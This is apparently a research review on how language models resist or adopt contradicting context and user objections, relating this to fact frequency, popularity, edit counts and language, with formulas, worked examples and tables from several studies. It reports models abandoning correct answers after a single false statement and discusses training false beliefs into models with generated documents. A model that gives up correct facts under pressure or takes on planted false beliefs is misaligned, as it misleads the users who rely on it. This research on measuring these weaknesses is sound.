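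In one version of the corpus, a person's frequency was inversely proportional to their rank, so the tenth-ranked person appeared a tenth as often as the first. Everyone in the top 5% should therefore appear at least 19 times as often as anyone in the bottom 5%. The team also gave each detail in the first paragraph about a person a 1% chance of being wrong.

By the end of training, the model mostly kept what it had learned about the most frequent 5% of people and followed the altered biography for the rarest 5%. Because the people were invented and their details random, fame, plausibility and the difficulty of the question cannot explain the difference. For rare people, the model also gave up some details that it could recall correctly when nothing contradicted them, as expected if it holds rare facts less firmly.

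Frequency produced this resistance only when the corpus contained errors. For the most frequent people, the model trained with 1% errors kept 97% of its answers, but a model trained on the same skewed corpus without errors kept only 19.5%. Apparently the model learned from the errors that earlier text in a document can be wrong. Without errors, copying from the document always worked, so training did not favor answering from memory over copying.

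In the versions where everyone appeared equally often, the model trained without errors gave correct details an average probability of 0.998, and the model trained with 1% errors gave them 0.997. A fact held at 0.998 has a firmness of at least ln(0.998/0.002), or about 6.2, against any single rival. Yet the model trained without errors consistently followed the altered biography, while the one trained with errors came to prefer its own answer. Their firmness was nearly the same, so the push from the altered biography must have differed. A model's resistance therefore depends both on how firmly it stores a fact and on how much weight it learned in training to give to the text in its context.

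Later training can change that weight. Kim and colleagues repeated the capitals test on two real models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests:

| Model | Real capital kept before tuning | Real capital kept after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 87% | 18% |
| OLMo 7B | 55% | 21% |

Tuning does not always have this effect. In the re-test by Fouilhé and colleagues, it lowered the share of remembered capitals by 10 points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 41 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. Nearly all chat models have been tuned this way, so results from base models do not reliably predict how much a chat model will resist. Comparing studies also requires caution, because untuned Pythia 6.9B kept 87% of its answers here and 34% in the re-test, which used a different prompt and different scoring.

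Two further studies trained false facts into existing models and then disputed them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. The model usually began to repeat a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Claims that contradict basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, took more documents.

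The team then had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Models trained on 40,000 documents mostly held on to the claims, except for some of the least plausible, while models that had seen the claims only in a prompt often gave them up. The debates did not compare different numbers of documents, so they do not show how much more durable a claim becomes with repetition.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a similar difference in Qwen3-8B using a test closer to user pressure. The user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources contradicted it. The model kept claims it had learned from training on 10,000 documents more often than claims supplied in the prompt. In both studies the objection was correct, so giving way was not sycophancy.

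### Why capitals are a narrow test

Even the rarest tenth of countries is well documented compared with other long-tail subjects. It includes places such as Akrotiri and Dhekelia, the British base areas on Cyprus, but most countries have thousands of web pages about them, and mid-sized models can name most of the capitals. A correlation among countries therefore covers the range from fairly well known to extremely well known and excludes obscure subjects such as the films of Gus Trikonis.

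The 47,299 prompts in the re-test also make the evidence look larger than it is, because they cover only 218 countries, about 22 in each tenth. With so few countries, chance alone can easily produce a rank correlation of up to about 0.13 in either direction. A few unusual names can also distort the result for a tenth. Pythia 160M kept 12% of its answers in the sixth tenth but almost none in the fifth and seventh, and several other weak models had a similar bump. A likely cause is that the scoring looked for the capital's name anywhere in the reply, so a model that only repeats "Luxembourg" gets credit for knowing the capital of Luxembourg.

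Averaged over all 31 models, the share of remembered answers was 58% for official languages, 30% for capitals and 7% for company headquarters. Some of the low rates reflect missing knowledge. For example, Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the book authors even without a contradiction. Fouilhé and colleagues analyzed the effect of frequency only for capitals.

Models may recall capitals in a way that is specific to geography. Yu and colleagues found that one of the 384 attention heads in Pythia 1.4B, the components that carry information between words, strongly promoted the remembered capital. When they reversed its contribution, the share of remembered answers fell from 43% to 4%, and the difference between common and rare countries disappeared. The head promoted mostly place names and nationalities. Reversing it did not make the model adopt false statements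 more often in a dataset of more varied facts, such as which company developed a product.

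## Corpus counts and susceptibility in the Pythia models

The capitals experiment tested one kind of fact about a couple of hundred countries. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) tested 122 kinds, using the same Pythia family and counts from the same corpus, the Pile. It is the most direct comparison so far between training-text counts and how far a statement moves a model's answer. As in the capitals experiment, the statements come before the question, and no user disputes the model's answer.

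The team measured changes in the model's probabilities, not just changes of answer. A count of changed answers would miss a statement that lowered the probability of the right answer from 95% to 51%, an example from *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024).

### The persuasion and susceptibility scores

A context here is a sentence placed in front of a question. Its persuasion score measures how far the model's answer with that context departs from its average answer over all the contexts in the sample:

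persuasion(c) = Σₐ P(a | c) ln [P(a | c) / P(a)]

The sum runs over every possible answer a. P(a | c) is the probability of that answer when context c precedes the question, and P(a) is the average of this probability over all contexts. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical.

The susceptibility score belongs to a question about one entity. It is the average of the persuasion scores over all contexts, which also equals a difference of two entropies:

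susceptibility = H(A) − H(A | C)

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 when one answer is certain and ln 2, or about 0.69, when two answers are equally likely. H(A) is the entropy of the answer distribution averaged over contexts, and H(A | C) is the average entropy once the context is known. The difference is the mutual information between context and answer, which measures how much knowing the context helps predict the model's answer.

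Suppose a model can name only Gus Trikonis or David Nutter as the director of *Supercock*, and two contexts are equally common. After a sentence naming Trikonis, the model gives Trikonis a probability of 0.9. After a sentence naming Nutter, it gives Trikonis 0.3. The average is 0.6, and the scores are:

- persuasion of the Trikonis sentence = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226
- persuasion of the Nutter sentence = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) ≈ 0.184
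- susceptibility = (0.226 + 0.184)/2 ≈ 0.205

The entropies give the same result. The answer distribution averaged over contexts has an entropy of 0.673. Knowing the context reduces this to 0.468 on average, a difference of 0.205.

Susceptibility compares each answer with the average across sentences, not with the model's answer to the bare question. It therefore measures how much the answer depends on which sentence precedes the question, which is related to, but not the same as, how easily the model gives up a fact it has learned. If both sentences named Nutter and both lowered the probability of Trikonis to 0.05, the average would also be 0.05 and the susceptibility would be zero, even though the model had given up Trikonis both times.

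### What the 600 contexts say

For each of 122 relations, such as capital, alumni and highest point, Du and colleagues sampled 50 real entities from YAGO, a public database of facts, and had GPT-4 invent 50 more of the same type. Adele is one of the real people, and Udo König is one of the invented ones. They then used templates to generate 600 contexts per relation, six for each entity: two plain statements ("The capital of X is Y"), two statements with "definitely" added, and two denials ("The capital of X is not Y").

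They asked about every entity in four ways, two open and two yes–no, and put each of the 600 contexts before each question. This made about 29 million prompts for each of six Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. To keep the computation manageable, they read only the next-token probabilities and treated these as the model's answer.

Only six of the 600 contexts mention the entity in the question, so a question about the capital of Slovenia usually follows a sentence about the capital of somewhere else. Contexts that mention the entity change the answer more. They had significantly higher persuasion scores than the others in 95% to 100% of the relations for open questions and in 83% to 100% for yes–no questions, depending on the model. But six contexts out of 600 can contribute little to the average.

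The follow-up by Liu and colleagues makes it possible to calculate how little. They used the same relations and the same mix of real and invented entities, with 256 contexts per question for the Pythia models, eight of which mentioned the entity. The average susceptibility of Pythia 6.9B on open questions was 0.61. If the 248 irrelevant contexts all had the same effect on the answer, the score could not exceed the entropy of a draw in which the eight relevant contexts are separate outcomes and all the others count as one:

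−(248/256) ln(248/256) − 8 × (1/256) ln(1/256) ≈ 0.20

So at least about two thirds of the average score comes from differences among statements about other entities. With six relevant contexts in 600, as in the original design, the same limit is only 0.07. A high susceptibility score on an open question therefore mostly reflects how much the model's next word about Slovenia depends on a preceding sentence about, say, France, which is closer to distraction than to contradiction.

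### Real and invented entities, frequent and rare ones

Pythia 6.9B was significantly less susceptible on real entities than on invented ones in 73 of the 122 relations for open questions and in 61 for yes–no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed no significant difference in any relation. Du and colleagues suggest that in the remaining relations the model knew little about the real entities either. For open questions, though not for yes–no questions, relations whose real entities appear more often in the Pile tended to show a clearer difference, which gives this explanation some support.

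Liu and colleagues found a slight difference in the same direction in six models. They also found that average susceptibility did not fall as models grew (0.30 for Pythia 70M and 0.34 for Pythia 6.9B). This is consistent with a growing gap between real and invented entities, because half the entities in the average are invented, and larger models can become steadier on the real ones without lowering the average.

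Their faster approximation, Fisher susceptibility, showed no difference between real and invented entities. It uses no contexts and estimates how much the answer would change if the numbers representing the question changed slightly. For Pythia 6.9B on open questions, it correlated with the original score at only 0.34, so the lack of a difference is weak evidence against an effect of familiarity. Liu and colleagues also say that the approximation may be at fault.

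An invented person has no real birthplace for the model to give up, so comparing real and invented entities shows what difference it makes to know something about an entity. It doesn't show whether a model holds on to a well-documented fact better than a barely documented one. To test that, Du and colleagues counted how often each real entity and its answer occur within 50 words of each other in about a third of the Pile. Kandpal and colleagues had counted names that occur anywhere in the same document, but names within 50 words of each other are more likely to belong to the same statement.

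The rank correlation between this count and susceptibility was −0.23 for Pythia 6.9B. The correlation is in the expected direction but weak. Its square implies that frequency accounts for about 5% of the variation in susceptibility ranks. Frequency mattered more for open questions than for yes–no questions.

The clearest pattern is that high susceptibility scores mostly disappear among frequent pairs of entity and answer, while scores among rare pairs range from low to high. Du and colleagues describe this as a falling upper bound and found it in all six models. They found it again when they replaced the corpus counts with the number of links an entity has in YAGO for the relation in question. A model's answer about a rare fact can apparently be very easy to sway but need not be, so rarity alone is a poor predictor of susceptibility for any one question.

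The upper bound may fall partly because of sample size. Rare pairs probably outnumber frequent ones, as they do in most collections of facts. Even if frequency has no effect, the highest value in a large group tends to exceed the highest value in a small one. Comparing the 90th percentile in each frequency range, for example, would avoid this problem. The correlation of −0.23 is calculated from all the pairs, not just the extremes.

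Errors in the counts have probably weakened the correlation. The team searched for exact names and had to remove about 200 entities whose names are also common English words, which cut the number of co-occurrences by a quarter. An exact search also misses indirect mentions like those Gottesman and colleagues labeled.

Combining the relations could instead have strengthened the correlation. The analysis averages each entity's scores over all the questions that apply to it and then ranks the entities together. Countries appear far more often in the Pile than most people or products, and a question about a country's official language has fewer plausible answers than one about a person's employer. So frequent entities could have low scores because of the questions asked about them. Du and colleagues report that the correlation varied greatly between relations, so the combined figure may describe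 few of them well.

### How much of the effect is room to move

Mutual information cannot exceed H(A), the entropy of the average answer. If contexts barely change a confident answer, the average stays concentrated on one name and the score must be low. The score can be higher when the model is uncertain. Models are more often uncertain about rare facts, and *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that fact frequency predicts correct recall from early in training onward. Some negative correlation between frequency and susceptibility should therefore appear even if every context puts equal pressure on every fact.

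The calculations in the table show how large this effect can be. In each row, the model again chooses between the real director and David Nutter, and two contexts are equally common. One is an unrelated sentence that does not affect the answer. The other lowers or raises the real director's log-probability lead by the stated amount.

| Second context | Probability of the real director, unrelated sentence | Probability of the real director, second context | Susceptibility | Change in Nutter's probability |
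|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Nutter, push of 1.0, firm answer | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.009 | +0.08 |
| Names Nutter, push of 1.0, weak answer | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.030 | +0.24 |
| Names the real director, lead raised by 1.0, weak answer | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.025 | −0.20 |
| Names Nutter, push of 5.9, firm answer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.49 | +0.90 |

The first two rows have the same push, but the weak answer is more than three times as susceptible. Researchers who observed only the scores could wrongly conclude that contexts push harder on rare facts.

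The last row shows that confidence does not guarantee a low score. The ceiling depends on how uncertain the answer is when averaged across contexts, so it rises if some contexts overturn a firm answer. Low scores for frequent entities therefore mean that the sampled contexts did not sway those answers much, but it is unclear from the scores whether the answers were firm or the contexts applied little pressure.

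Part of this room for answers to shift is a real weakness, since less firm answers flip more easily. But the score also counts uncertainty unrelated to knowledge. In Liu and colleagues' results, Llama 3 8B Instruct had an average susceptibility of 0.27 when open queries were phrased as questions and 1.05 when they were phrased as unfinished sentences, such as "Here Comes the Sun is performed by". The facts were the same, but far more words can plausibly continue a sentence than answer a question.

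*DYNAMICQA* (2024), which includes disputed facts and facts that change over time, also suggests that popular facts resist contradiction because the learned answer is more likely to begin with. Its data do not clearly support this explanation. According to Jeripity Venkata, resistance had almost no correlation (0.003) with semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about the meaning of a model's answers, and a weak correlation with popularity (0.10 in absolute value). Initial uncertainty therefore explains little of the resistance in that dataset. It may explain more in the Pythia results, where the score also reflects uncertainty about wording.

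Du and colleagues did not compare frequent and rare entities for which the Pythia models start with equally firm answers. That comparison would show whether frequency lowers susceptibility only by making the initial answers firmer. If frequency and susceptibility were still correlated, contexts would also have a weaker effect on frequent facts even when the initial answers are equally firm.

### From susceptibility to giving way to a user

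The susceptibility score also doesn't show whether context strengthened the model's answer or changed it. In the third row of the table, a sentence that names the real director strengthens the answer, and the resulting susceptibility is almost as high as when the model switches to Nutter. Du and colleagues included such agreeing contexts on purpose because they wanted to measure every influence of context.

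The effect is visible in the team's yes–no questions, where the correct answer is always "Yes". On these questions, the entities for which the model most often kept its original answer tended to have higher susceptibility scores. The team attributes this to some contexts making the model more confident in "Yes".

Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, address this with a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a model moves toward a chosen answer. In its simplest form, the score is the change in that answer's probability, as in the last column of the table. They tested it on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with 500 questions about official languages, each asked after a false statement. Scores were generally higher when the model gave the false language as its answer, though some were high when it did not. They did not relate the scores to how often each country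 appears in a training corpus.

The original persuasion score is a weaker guide to a model's final answer. Du and colleagues had Pythia 6.9B write out its answers, then compared the contexts whose answer it adopted with those that failed to change its answer. The first group had significantly higher scores in 59% of the relations for open questions, but in only 34% for yes–no questions.

Reading only the next token introduces further errors. Suppose a model knows that David Fincher directed *Gone Girl* and a context names David Nutter. Both answers begin with "David", so the score could miss the change of director. It could also register a large change if the context only led the model to begin with "The director was" instead of the name. Nguyen and colleagues also read only the next token, whereas *DYNAMICQA* samples whole answers and groups them by meaning before comparing them.

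The larger gap for studying user pressure is that nobody checked what the models knew. The frequency analysis includes every real entity whose answer the team could count, whether or not Pythia 6.9B could answer the question on its own. In some of the most susceptible pairs, the model was therefore probably giving up a guess rather than a fact it knew.

Pythia models are also base models, and as with the capitals, the evidence on the effect of assistant training is mixed. Liu and colleagues found somewhat higher average susceptibility in two Llama chat models than in their base versions. By contrast, Du, Wastl and colleagues (*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, 2026) found that most instruction-tuned models adopted false statements less often than their base versions did, when each model was tested only on facts it knew.

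The Pythia study therefore supports only the conclusion that the text before a question sways a model somewhat less when the question is about a frequently documented entity. It does not establish that a model that knows both directors would give up Trikonis sooner than Nolan when a user insists on Nutter. Researchers could now test this on a more recent chat model, because *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* describes a searchable index of the training corpus of OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B. They would need to count how often each fact appears in that index, keep only the facts that the model reliably recalls, and measure the lead of its answer over the user's candidate before and after the user objects.

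## Popularity compared with other reasons a fact resists contradiction

The Pythia experiments did not check whether a model gave up anything it knew. Two studies of chat models came closer to doing so by recording each model's own answer before showing it a passage that contradicted it. Their results on popularity seem to conflict. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models kept more of their answers about popular subjects. In *DYNAMICQA* (2024), popularity hardly mattered, and the number of edits to a fact's entry in Wikidata mattered more. Both studies took questions from PopQA, and neither used social pressure.

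### Choosing between two passages

Xie and colleagues first asked each model for an answer and a passage explaining it. They then chose a rival answer of the same type and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. For example, if a model answered that Demis Hassabis was chief scientist of Google DeepMind, ChatGPT might make up evidence that Jeff Dean held the post.

A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. The team also showed each model its own passage, asked the question again and dropped the question if the answer changed. GPT-4 changed 4% of its answers in this test, and Vicuna-33B changed 17%. After these checks, 9,544 of the 14,267 PopQA questions remained for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. The team deliberately kept wrong answers if they passed, so the checks don't establish that a model knew the fact.

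The models then chose between their own answer, the rival answer and "uncertain". The team used these choices to calculate Longpre and colleagues' memorization ratio, which here is the share of choices that went to the model's own answer, excluding "uncertain".

When eight models saw two opposing passages and none in support, their ratios ranged from 2% to 16%, with GPT-4 at 9%. When they saw one passage for each side, GPT-4's ratio was about 65% overall and about 80% on the most popular questions. Xie and colleagues suggest that models form stronger beliefs about popular entities because the models saw these entities more often in training.

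The opposing passages alone were too strong to reveal much about firmness. In 91% of 1,000 sampled cases where Llama 2 7B adopted the rival answer from a single opposing passage, it gave that answer at least 95% of the probability. Its own answer then trailed by at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, in log probability, so the push exceeded the firmness by at least that much. Even the few answers that survived opposing passages were not always firm. The team read 50 of them and attributed 34 to ambiguous passages, common sense or questions that suggested their own answer.

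When the models saw both passages, popularity was only one of several influences on their answers. Llama 2 7B kept 33% of its answers when its own passage came first and 83% when it came last, although order hardly affected GPT-4. Length also mattered for ChatGPT, which chose the rival answer in 57% of cases when a full passage supported it, but in only 19% when the bare answer replaced that passage. Shortening the passage on the model's own side to the bare answer made almost no difference. A user who just insists on David Nutter is closer to the bare-answer case, but in this test ChatGPT could still consult a passage supporting its own answer, which it would not have in such a conversation.

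The rise with popularity may also have a simpler explanation. On popular questions, the model's answer is more often correct and the opposing passage false. For example, after a model correctly named Paris as the capital of the Kingdom of France, the opposing passage falsely claimed that it was Néma. On a question about the producer of *The Cardinal*, a model wrongly answered Martin Ransohoff, and the opposing passage correctly named Otto Preminger. Cases where the model was wrong and the passage right were common, since GPT-4 was wrong on 49% of the PopQA questions before the checks.

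Suppose a model keeps 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, regardless of how popular the subject is. If it is right about 30% of obscure subjects and 90% of famous ones, its memorization ratio will be 52% for obscure subjects and 76% for famous ones. Popularity would raise the ratio without making any correct answer harder to overturn. The 80% for GPT-4 is therefore compatible with firmer knowledge of popular facts but is not good evidence for it.

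### Page views against edit counts

*DYNAMICQA* looked for a different source of resistance. A training corpus may contain several versions of a fact that changes over time or that people disagree about. The paper could not search the training corpora of its three models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B), so it counted Wikidata edits to each subject-relation pair instead. It labeled 2,495 PopQA facts "temporal" because they had more than one edit, and sampled 2,500 others as "static". It also collected 694 disputed questions from controversial Wikipedia articles.

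Each model answered questions about the PopQA facts without a passage, with a real Wikipedia passage, and with a copy of that passage in which a similar entity replaced the answer. To compute its persuasion score, the team grouped sampled answers by meaning and took the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions over these groups without and with the passage. The score that Du and colleagues used for the Pythia models does not make this direct comparison with answers to the question alone.

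However, the score can be above zero even when a passage has no effect. Suppose a model sometimes answers Trikonis and sometimes Nutter, in the same proportions before and after reading the passage. The average includes the comparison of Trikonis with Nutter, which raises the score above zero.

For Llama 2 on the edited facts, the correlations with persuasion were:

| Property of the fact | Correlation with persuasion | Share of variance (the square) |
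|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | −0.27 | 7% |
| Page views of the subject | +0.10 | 1% |
| Uncertainty of the answer without a passage | 0.003 | 0% |

Jeripity Venkata cites the popularity correlation as −0.10, which would mean that popular facts resisted contradiction slightly more, but the original paper reports +0.101, which means that they resisted slightly less. A separate regression on several properties does give popularity a negative coefficient, but in one version of the paper it is −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with −0.65 for edits and −0.16 for the popularity of the answer. The regression explains 18.5% of the variance in that version of the paper and 14% in another.

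The regression also controls for the model's uncertainty after it read the passage. Because the passage affects that uncertainty, controlling for it can change the sign of other coefficients, so neither sign reliably shows whether popularity protects an answer.

The page views may also be a problem. The team describes standardizing them but doesn't mention taking their logarithm, which *When Not to Trust Language Models* did. If the team skipped that step, a few extremely famous subjects would dominate the correlation and could hide a steady trend among the rest.

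In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote that summarizes the work, team member Augenstein (2025) calls changeability the strongest and most consistent sign that a model will resist, ahead of popularity. The regressions for Mistral and Qwen2 support this less clearly. For Mistral, the coefficients were −0.05 for edits and −0.06 for the popularity of the answer. For Qwen2, they were −0.07 and −0.06. The popularity of the subject had a smaller but statistically significant effect in both models. Edits were clearly a stronger predictor than popularity only in Llama 2.

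### Most persuaded answers were not knowledge

A larger problem is that the models knew few of the answers. The original study reports that they answered only 7% to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly without a passage. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, found an error in the released code that had lowered these figures, but the corrected range is still only 12% to 23%.

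The team counted a case as persuaded if the model's answer did not match the passage at first but did after the model read it. This includes cases in which the model did not know the answer and copied it from the passage. Results from the reproduction by Dey and colleagues can be used to calculate the minimum share of persuaded cases that began without a correct answer. For example, Llama 2 answered 23.0% of the static questions correctly on its own and was persuaded in 72.5% of cases. Even if it gave up every correct answer, it must have started with a wrong answer or none in the other 49.5% of cases, which make up 68% of the persuaded cases.

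| Model and type of fact | Correct without a passage | Persuaded | Persuaded cases with no correct answer to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, static | 23.0% | 72.5% | at least 68% |
| Llama 2, temporal | 17.7% | 57.7% | at least 69% |
| Mistral, static | 16.6% | 68.5% | at least 76% |
| Mistral, temporal | 12.0% | 51.1% | at least 77% |
| Qwen2, static | 21.2% | 59.1% | at least 64% |
| Qwen2, temporal | 15.7% | 44.0% | at least 64% |

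These minimums are approximate because sampled answers vary. The true shares are probably higher, since the models are unlikely to have given up every correct answer. Most of the persuasion in DYNAMICQA therefore filled a gap in the model's knowledge or corrected a mistake, rather than overriding something the model knew.

Llama 2 was persuaded 15 percentage points less often on temporal facts than on static ones, but it repeated its original answer only about 4 points more often (7.4% against 3.6%). The lower persuasion on temporal facts therefore doesn't mainly reflect models keeping their original answers. Some repeated answers may have gone uncounted because the wording changed, but in many of the remaining cases the model probably gave a third answer, perhaps because the passages about edited facts were harder to use.

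Better evidence comes from a test that Dey and colleagues borrowed from MULAN, a benchmark by Fierro and colleagues (2024). The test uses only facts that a model answers correctly and with high confidence. The model is prompted to imagine that the fact is different and then complete a sentence about it. The table shows how often models adopted the false answer on the DYNAMICQA facts.

| Model | Static facts | Temporal facts |
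|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 55% | 56% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 44% | 27% |
| Falcon | 39% | 27% |
| Falcon Instruct | 53% | 20% |

Three of the four models held on to the edited facts more often, so questions the models could not answer do not fully explain the link between edits and resistance. But a model that complies with "imagine that" is following an instruction rather than giving up the fact.

The result was the opposite on MULAN's own facts, which are classed as changeable based on their relation and on whether Wikidata lists several values over time. Llama 2 Chat adopted the false answer for 52% of changeable facts and 39% of fixed facts with a single answer. Dey and colleagues also tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and only the middle one showed a clear difference in this direction. The rates for the smallest and largest differed by less than one percentage point. The effect of changeability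 seems to depend on how it is defined and on the model.

### How often a fact appears and whether its sources agree

The comparison of page views with edits rests on Jeripity Venkata's distinction between the strength of a stored fact, meaning how often the model encountered it in training, and its uniqueness, meaning whether the training text consistently gives one answer. A fact that appears in thousands of documents can be strong without being unique if those documents give two different answers. A weak fact, found in only ten documents, can still be unique if they all agree.

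A simplified model shows how the two properties could affect firmness. Suppose a model's probabilities follow the number of documents supporting each answer, plus one imaginary document for every candidate so that no probability is zero. Its firmness against a rival is then

firmness = ln[(documents for own answer + 1) / (documents for rival + 1)]

The table applies this to a film's director. No document names David Nutter, but in two of the cases, some documents credit another director.

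| Documents about the film's director | Firmness against the other credited director | Firmness against David Nutter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, all agreeing | (no other name) | 6.9 |
| 10, all agreeing | (no other name) | 2.4 |
| 1,000, divided 600 to 400 | 0.40 | 6.4 |
| 10, divided 6 to 4 | 0.34 | 1.9 |

When training documents disagree about who the director was, the model's answer is very weak against a user who names the other credited director, but hardly weaker against one who names Nutter. Resistance to Nutter depends mainly on how many documents support the model's answer. A study of consistency should therefore contradict the model with the other version of the fact, such as a previous officeholder. DYNAMICQA used similar entities instead, so even a perfect measure of disagreement might not have predicted less resistance in its tests.

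This model does not explain why edited facts resisted more. One possibility is that a model learns to discount statements about a fact when its training texts disagree about that fact. Kim and colleagues found that errors in training taught a model to rely on its memory instead of a document, but they varied the errors across the whole corpus, not for individual facts. None of these studies tested whether disagreement about a particular fact has the same effect.

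The simpler possibility is that edit counts do not measure disagreement. Many PopQA relations, such as who directed a film, hardly ever change. Dey and colleagues point out that 1,369 of the 2,495 temporal facts had only two edits, which could be corrections or synonyms. A film with several producers might also need several edits even if all its sources agree. In Dey and colleagues' tests, all four models were slightly more confident about the edited facts than about the static ones, although competing versions should have made them less confident. Edit counts may partly reflect how much attention a fact receives, which would make them another proxy for its frequency.

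Jeripity Venkata analyzed popularity and edit counts together for five chat models and found that only popularity predicted resistance to contradiction. However, the edit counts covered the subject's whole Wikidata entry, not just the fact being contradicted.

### Whether better-resourced languages resist more

Comparing languages is another way to vary how much training text supports a fact, because models are usually trained on far more English than Swahili. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, selected 898 PopQA questions from the data of Xie and colleagues and translated them into nine other languages. Six models answered each question three times without a passage, and the most common answer counted as the model's initial answer. The models then received a contradicting passage in the same language.

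The table gives the share of correct answers the models kept. The last column leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, which kept an unusually high 26% of its correct answers in Icelandic.

| Language | Correct without a passage | Correct answers kept, six models | Correct answers kept, without Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 28% | 16.4% | 15.4% |
| Japanese | 28% | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| English | 47% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
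| German | 44% | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| French | 43% | 12.8% | 12.5% |
| Turkish | 36% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| Bengali | 21% | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Icelandic | 31% | 14.3% | 12.0% |
| Swahili | 31% | 11.1% | 10.9% |
| Afrikaans | 39% | 10.7% | 9.8% |

Across all six models, Icelandic ranks above English, so the order does not follow the amount of text available in each language. Without Llama, the five languages with the most text come first and Icelandic, Swahili and Afrikaans come last. That fits the idea that more training text makes answers more resistant to contradiction, but removing a model after seeing its results can easily create a pattern. The differences are also small. A typical model started with only about 250 correct answers in Chinese, so a gap of two or three points could be due to chance.

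The comparison also covers different facts in each language. The models answered 47% of the questions correctly in English but only 28% in Chinese, and the facts they got right in Chinese were probably more famous on average. The models could therefore resist contradiction more often in Chinese even if using Chinese made them no more likely to resist on any given fact. To remove this effect, a study would have to compare only facts that a model gets right in both languages.

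On a second set of questions, which require several steps of reasoning, the models kept an average of 30.7% of their correct answers in English, 30.5% in Icelandic and 28.3% in Chinese. Zhao and colleagues conclude that resistance rises with the amount of training text in a language, but these averages give only limited support for that.

The low rates in both sets also reflect the prompt's instruction to answer "based on the provided Context". A model could keep a correct answer only by going against both this instruction and the passage. A user who disputes an answer about *Supercock* usually gives no such instruction, so these rates are a poor estimate of how often a model would give up the answer "Gus Trikonis" in conversation.

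## Contradicting five chat models on famous and obscure facts

The questions about *The Dark Knight* and *Supercock* come from an experiment that Jeripity Venkata published in May 2026. It tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash by contradicting their answers within a conversation. Four of the five gave up answers about obscure subjects much more often than those about famous ones. However, the contradiction came from an unnamed source rather than the user's own opinion, and the analysis combines right first answers with wrong ones.

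### What the models saw

The 450 PopQA questions are split into three tiers of 150 by their subjects' page views. Each model first answered every question without any document. GPT-5.5 got 62% right, Claude 52%, Llama 49%, Gemini 46% and DeepSeek 40%. Jeripity Venkata then paired each question with a false answer, such as David Nutter for the director of *Supercock*, and stated it in a short, confident sentence that served as the contradicting document. The conditions differ in what surrounds that sentence.

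| Condition | What the model saw | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Document alone | The false statement and the question, with no earlier answer | 450 |
| Answer reported in the same message | A reminder of what the model "previously stated", then the false statement and the question | 450 |
| Answer in an earlier turn | The question, the model's own answer as its reply, then a message that a new source disagrees, with the false name and the question again | 450 |
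| Document-only instruction | An order to use the document and no prior knowledge, then the false statement and the question | 100 |
| Own-knowledge instruction | A warning that the document may contain errors and an order to answer from the model's own knowledge, then the false statement and the question | 100 |

The third condition is the main test because it is the only one in which the model's answer appears in the conversation as something the model said. A reply counted as a switch if it gave the false name. The scoring matched only name parts of at least six characters, so it could miss replies that gave just a short surname.

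### Switch rates for famous and obscure subjects

The table shows how often each model switched to the false answer in the main test.

| Model | Least popular third | Middle third | Most popular third | Difference, least minus most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% | 23.6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% | 23.6 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% | 30.8 points |
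| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% | 21.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% | 1.5 points |

With about 150 questions in each tier, chance could move Claude's difference by about 8 points in either direction and DeepSeek's by about 11. The differences in the first four models are too large to be explained by chance, but too imprecise to rank those models by how much popularity affects them. Gemini switched so often that its rates could hardly differ between tiers.

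The rates for famous subjects are also high. Claude and GPT-5.5 gave up about seven in ten of their answers about these subjects after a single sentence from an unnamed source. In the discussion of safety, Jeripity Venkata gives GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts as 94.6% and concludes that a false document would almost certainly override the model's correct answer about who directed *Interstellar*. But 94.6% is the rate for the least popular third of subjects. The rate for the most popular third is 71.0%, which is still poor but leaves the model a fair chance of keeping its correct answer, Christopher Nolan.

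DeepSeek appears to be the most resistant model partly because of how the replies were scored. About a quarter of its replies (25.5%) named neither its own answer nor the false one, compared with 0.7% to 5.9% for the other models. The table appears to count these replies as not switching, since only that reading reproduces the published test statistics. DeepSeek stood by its answer in only about 21% of cases, slightly less often than Llama (22% to 27%). When it named one of the two answers, it chose the false one 72% of the time.

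### The regressions

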